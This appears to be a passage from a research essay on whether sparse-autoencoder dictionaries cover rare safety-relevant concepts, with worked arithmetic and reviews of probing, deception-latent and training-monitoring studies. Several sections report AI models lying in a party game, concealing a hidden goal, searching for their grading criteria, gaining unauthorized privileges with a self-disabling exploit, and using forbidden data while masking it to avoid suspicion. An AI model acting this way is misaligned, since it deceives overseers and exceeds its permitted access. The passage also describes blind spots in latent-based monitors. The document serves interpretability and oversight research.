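If a concept occurs once per 100 million tokens, training a dictionary on 10 billion tokens includes about 100 occurrences of it. With batches of 4,096 tokens, about one batch in 24,000 contains the concept. The occurrences may come from a handful of documents, which would make them less varied than 100 independent examples. We can't determine from Ruetz and Schnass's sample-size theorem whether 100 occurrences are enough.

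Leaving the concept out of the dictionary barely raises the reconstruction loss. If the dictionary leaves 20% of the activations' squared length unexplained, and the missing concept accounts for another 5% on the tokens where it occurs, the omission raises the total error by 2.5 parts in a billion.

Resampling is unlikely to find it. The 2023 procedure picks inputs with probability proportional to the square of their loss. The loss on the concept's tokens is 25% instead of 20%, so each is about 1.6 times as likely to be picked as an average token. With 10,000 dead latents to reset in each of four rounds, the expected number of resets that copy one of these tokens is at most 0.0006. Even a latent that copied one would be a mixture that also fires on many other inputs, and it would train on those for about 24,000 steps before the concept appeared again.

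AuxK sends the residual on every token to the dead latents, including the 100 tokens where the concept occurs. But if AuxK selects a dead latent on every token, only 1/4,096 of that latent's training signal in a batch comes from the concept. If the other tokens pull in random directions, their combined pull is about 64 times that of one token. At a learning rate of 0.0001, all 100 occurrences together would raise the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder column and the missing direction by at most about 0.01. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity larger than that in magnitude.

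A latent that already fires on this concept and almost nothing else can align with it much more easily. Because of how Adam scales its steps, a single occurrence could move each weight by about a fifth of its typical size, so a few occurrences might be enough. The main obstacle in this example is therefore getting a latent to specialise. The next is keeping it specialised, since AuxK would treat it as dead for most of the time between occurrences.

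### Reconstruction error doesn't measure importance

The same arithmetic applies to any rule that chooses replacements by reconstruction error. Under resampling, the number of latents reassigned to a kind of content is proportional to its frequency times its squared loss, whether or not the content matters to an auditor. A formatting quirk that occurs once per thousand tokens and is equally hard to reconstruct would get 100,000 times as many latents as the rare concept. A larger loss on the rare concept can't close that gap. If the average error is 20% of the squared length, an input whose reconstruction fails completely has five times the average loss, so it is only 25 times as likely to be chosen as an average input.

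Definitions of a dead latent can have the same bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of treating latents that activate less than 0.01% of the time as dead. A perfect latent for the concept above would count as dead, because it would fire 10,000 times less often than that threshold. Most latents in a large dictionary would also count as dead, because with 16 million latents and 32 active per token, the average latent fires on 0.0002% of tokens. The survey also says that the threshold should depend on the setting.

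### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical safety task, detecting whether a chatbot user wants to do harm. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests, with or without jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals). Others were harmless, including some that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

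The baseline was a linear probe, which learns a single weighted sum of the raw activations from labelled examples. Each classifier's score was the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and above 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 latents could, and they worked almost perfectly on prompts like those in training, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds.

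These autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, so the team also fine-tuned them on conversations. The fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on completeness, they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the raw activations. The score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on new kinds (0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoder). The reconstructions had lost information useful for recognising unfamiliar forms of harm, and testing only on familiar prompts would have missed almost all of this loss.

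Smith and colleagues list missing directions as one of several possible causes. Another is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. The classifiers may also have relied on latents for patterns that happened to accompany harm in the training set.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse classifiers don't test completeness, because even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than a linear probe. This objection is fair for the comparison with 20 latents, but it applies less to the probe on reconstructions, which could use every latent. Either missing atoms or inaccurate activations could have caused that probe's loss in performance.

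Other comparisons gave similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that classifiers built on latents sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested lie detection in Gemma 2 27B and found that latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a set of lies told under pressure to cause harm, where latents improved some of the classifiers.

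### Do deception latents fire when a model lies?

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested latents chosen by their labels, as an auditor might do. They put language models into the last round of a party game. The model secretly leads one faction, the other players ask which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it answers truthfully. All 38 models lied at least once.

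They then examined lies with GemmaScope, Google's public collection of autoencoders. Latents with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the examples. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. They also turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. Suppressing latents for bananas with the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

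The study is small, with between two and 30 trials per model, and it can't distinguish a missing latent from a misleading label. A latent may be labelled "deception" because it fires on stories about betrayal. Templeton and colleagues warned about this when they found such latents in Claude, since knowing about lies differs from telling them. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steers latents from a related kind of dictionary, and several have labels such as "secret", "reveal" and "disclosure", which are topics that also come up in honest text.

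In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts meant to elicit insider trading. They ignored the labels and compared activations across the whole dictionary. Responses in which the model made the trade formed different clusters from refusals. However, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These differences may only reflect that one group of responses contains trades and the other doesn't.

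The evidence is stronger that some dictionaries contain relevant latents. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* used a public autoencoder on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hide a goal. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 43 latents differed between answers in which the model concealed the goal and answers in which it confessed. The difference also appeared in a separate release of the data. It disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations instead of the model's answers alone, so an auditor who looks at the wrong tokens can miss a useful latent. Some of the 43 also reflected ways of speaking that the model already had before the deceptive training.

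This result required examples of both concealment and confession. An auditor who suspects an unknown kind of deception has no such pairs.

### Latents in published alignment assessments

Developers have nonetheless begun to use latents when they assess new models. For the alignment assessment in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, Anthropic examined the model's internals. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, researchers found that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, fired more often as post-training went on. They then steered the model along these latents to study how awareness of being tested affected its behaviour.

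For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic used latents to monitor training on a large scale:

1. Choose concepts in advance, such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being evaluated, and use contrasting pairs of examples to find latents for them.
2. Regularly sample transcripts from post-training and record the highest activation of each chosen latent.
3. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the top 1% compared with a calibration set.
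4. Group the flagged transcripts with the help of Claude, and remove groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept.
5. Review the most worrying groups by hand.

A latent for strategic manipulation flagged a transcript in which the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. In another case, an early version of the model gained privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards. Latents for concealment and manipulation fired as it did so. These findings are valid even if the rest of the dictionary is incomplete. But reviewers only see the transcripts that latents flag, so they can't estimate how many similar ones the latents missed.

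In one episode, Anthropic did draw a conclusion from inactive latents. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task anyway. It used the answer and adjusted its stated uncertainty to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic concluded that the search itself was an accident. Latents for cheating fired later in the same transcript, so the dictionary had some relevant latents, which makes their inactivity during the search stronger evidence. But planning an apparent accident may be a separate, rarer concept that has no latent.

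Anthropic used probes and a model that describes activations in words to look for evaluation awareness in its automated audits. In the scenarios left after filtering, 7.6% of the audited model's turns showed awareness of being evaluated, mostly without the model mentioning it, and 9.4% were ambiguous.

OpenAI has mostly used latents to explain misbehaviour it already knew about. In 2025, it reported a latent for a "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o, found by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning and found latents for a helpful assistant among them.

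Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Their alternative estimates how much each latent contributed to a given response:

δⱼ = −(g · dⱼ)((y − ȳ) · dⱼ)

Here y is the activation vector, ȳ is its average over many prompts, dⱼ is the latent's decoder column, and g is the gradient of the response's log-loss with respect to y. The score is high if y extends unusually far along dⱼ and moving further in that direction would make the response more likely. The researchers subtract the score for a good response to the same prompt, average the difference over many response pairs, and test the top 100 latents by steering.

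They used 35 pairs of responses for a model that gave misaligned answers after training on false health information, and 148 for one that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, their method found more latents that changed the behaviour than a comparison of activations did, and the same latent ranked first. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. They named it "provocative" because it responds to heated political writing. A search for labels about dishonesty or flattery would probably have missed it.

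The formula uses only the decoder column, not the encoder, so it can give a high score to a dead latent whose column points in a useful direction. Orthogonal matching pursuit can likewise select such a latent. The formula can't identify a direction that is missing from the dictionary.

### Discovery and detection

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the disappointing results come from giving dictionaries the wrong task. In detection and steering, the researcher specifies a concept in advance, and simpler methods work well. A reconstruction also can't contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on the activations has an advantage. Dictionaries do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, for example when asking what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

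Latents helped Smith and colleagues notice that all the questions in their original data were in the harmless set, so a classifier could have learned to detect question marks. They think they might have missed this with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such flaws with simple baselines and got similar results.

An incomplete dictionary can still be useful in an audit, because a latent that exposes a hidden goal is valuable even if a thousand others are missing. But failing to find a latent for a concept is still weak evidence that the model lacks that concept, since undiscovered concepts are probably rarer than average and dictionaries cover rare concepts worst.

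Marks thinks many researchers valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation. Marks accepts that these researchers have good reason to be disappointed, but expects most of the benefit of interpretability to come from elsewhere. Marks sees more promise in overseeing a model's reasoning when no labelled data can isolate the part that matters, such as whether the model is stating what is true or what the user believes. An approximate dictionary could help with that, provided it covers the relevant concept.

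### Training on targeted data

One remedy for concepts that are too rare in ordinary text is to make them more common in the training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small set of examples, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and fine-tune an existing autoencoder on them. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of examples into 13.9 million tokens of training text. At the same sparsity, the resulting autoencoder for Gemma 2B preserved the model's predictions on physics papers better than one fine-tuned on general text. Its latents also promoted more of the rare words in those papers.

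If retrieval found all 100 occurrences in the worked example's 10 billion tokens and placed them in a set of 13.9 million tokens, the concept would occur once per 139,000 tokens. Under the 2024 rule, it would then have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary with about 140,000 living latents, rather than the 100 million needed without retrieval. However, nobody has tested the rule on fine-tuned dictionaries, and someone has to supply the first examples for retrieval.

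Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. For N tokens with losses L₁ to L_N, they minimise

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)).

When t is close to zero, this is the average loss. When t is large, the worst-reconstructed token in the batch dominates. If that token contains the rare concept, its weight in the batch rises from 1/4,096 to nearly one. In other batches, the weight goes to whichever token is hardest to reconstruct. That token may be an outlier, so the method shares a weakness with K-SVD's replacement rule. It can also leave many latents inactive when the sparsity level is very high or very low.

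Their most practical test used a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents that encoded gender and measured accuracy on all four combinations of gender and profession. The table gives the lowest of the four accuracies, which was 24.4% before any correction.

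| Dictionary | Latents | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionaries, specialisation improved the result by 12.5 points before the classifier was retrained, but by only half a point afterwards. The benefit lasted after retraining when the general dictionary was missing seven eighths of its latents, which suggests that targeted training helps most where coverage is poor. But gender is a common concept, and Marks notes that deleting gendered words also works well on this task.

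Muhamed and colleagues left applications to AI safety for later work. In the closest follow-up, Google DeepMind fine-tuned sparse autoencoders on conversations, which closed half the gap to the linear probe. The team also added its probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data, sometimes repeating them, and saw no significant difference. A shortage of examples was therefore probably not the main problem for harmful intent.

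Labelled examples can also be used to fix a latent's direction, as Tang and colleagues do in feature anchoring. They did not test it on safety concepts. An anchored latent covers a concept that somebody has already named, and a probe is usually an easier way to detect such a concept. Anchoring would help an auditor more if it led nearby latents to learn related concepts that nobody had labelled.

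### Probes as a check on the dictionary

Probes can also locate gaps in a dictionary. For a concept with labelled examples, an auditor can train one probe on the raw activations and another on the reconstructions, then find the single latent that best detects the concept. If only the probe on the raw activations works, the autoencoder has lost the information. If both probes work but no single latent does, the information is spread over several latents. If one latent works alone, the concept is covered. The examples should include unfamiliar forms of the concept, because Google DeepMind found the loss almost entirely on those.

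Repeating this for many concepts gives an estimate of the miss rate. Even if all 30 concepts in a test have latents, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate also holds only for concepts like those tested. People can label only concepts they have thought of, and these are probably more common in text than the ones auditors most need to find. Grouping the results by how often each concept occurs would at least show how quickly coverage falls as concepts get rarer.

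A probe may succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, so a gap in performance between the probe and a latent isn't always due to a flaw in the dictionary.

### Evidence that revival improves safety coverage

No experiment appears to have directly tested whether reviving dead latents gives a dictionary more safety-relevant features. In the closest experiment, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reset a random share of the latents before fine-tuning on conversations, in case the existing ones were already "taken" and couldn't adapt. The resets didn't significantly change how well harmful intent was detected, and descriptions of the latents became somewhat less accurate. But this is weak evidence about rare features, because the resets affected live latents as well as dead ones and harmful intent is one broad concept.

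The case for revival rests on inference. Simon and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The 2024 rule, which depends on the number of living latents, can be used to estimate roughly what revival could achieve. If all 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary had been alive, the cut-off would have moved from about once per 12 million tokens to once per 34 million. A concept that occurs once per 100 million would still be three times too rare. This estimate also assumes that revived latents learn the next most common concepts, but they might instead duplicate or subdivide concepts that already have latents. Better reconstruction wouldn't show that revival had helped, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

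A direct test would be to train two autoencoders that differ only in whether dead latents are revived, then check both for the same safety concepts, sorted by frequency. Detecting an increase in coverage from 60% to 70% would take roughly 350 concepts per autoencoder if each were checked against a separate, independent list, and probably fewer with a shared list. Templeton and colleagues used at least 400 names in their test of elements, cities, animals and foods, so a test of this size is manageable. Finding several hundred safety concepts with reliable labels and known frequencies would be harder.
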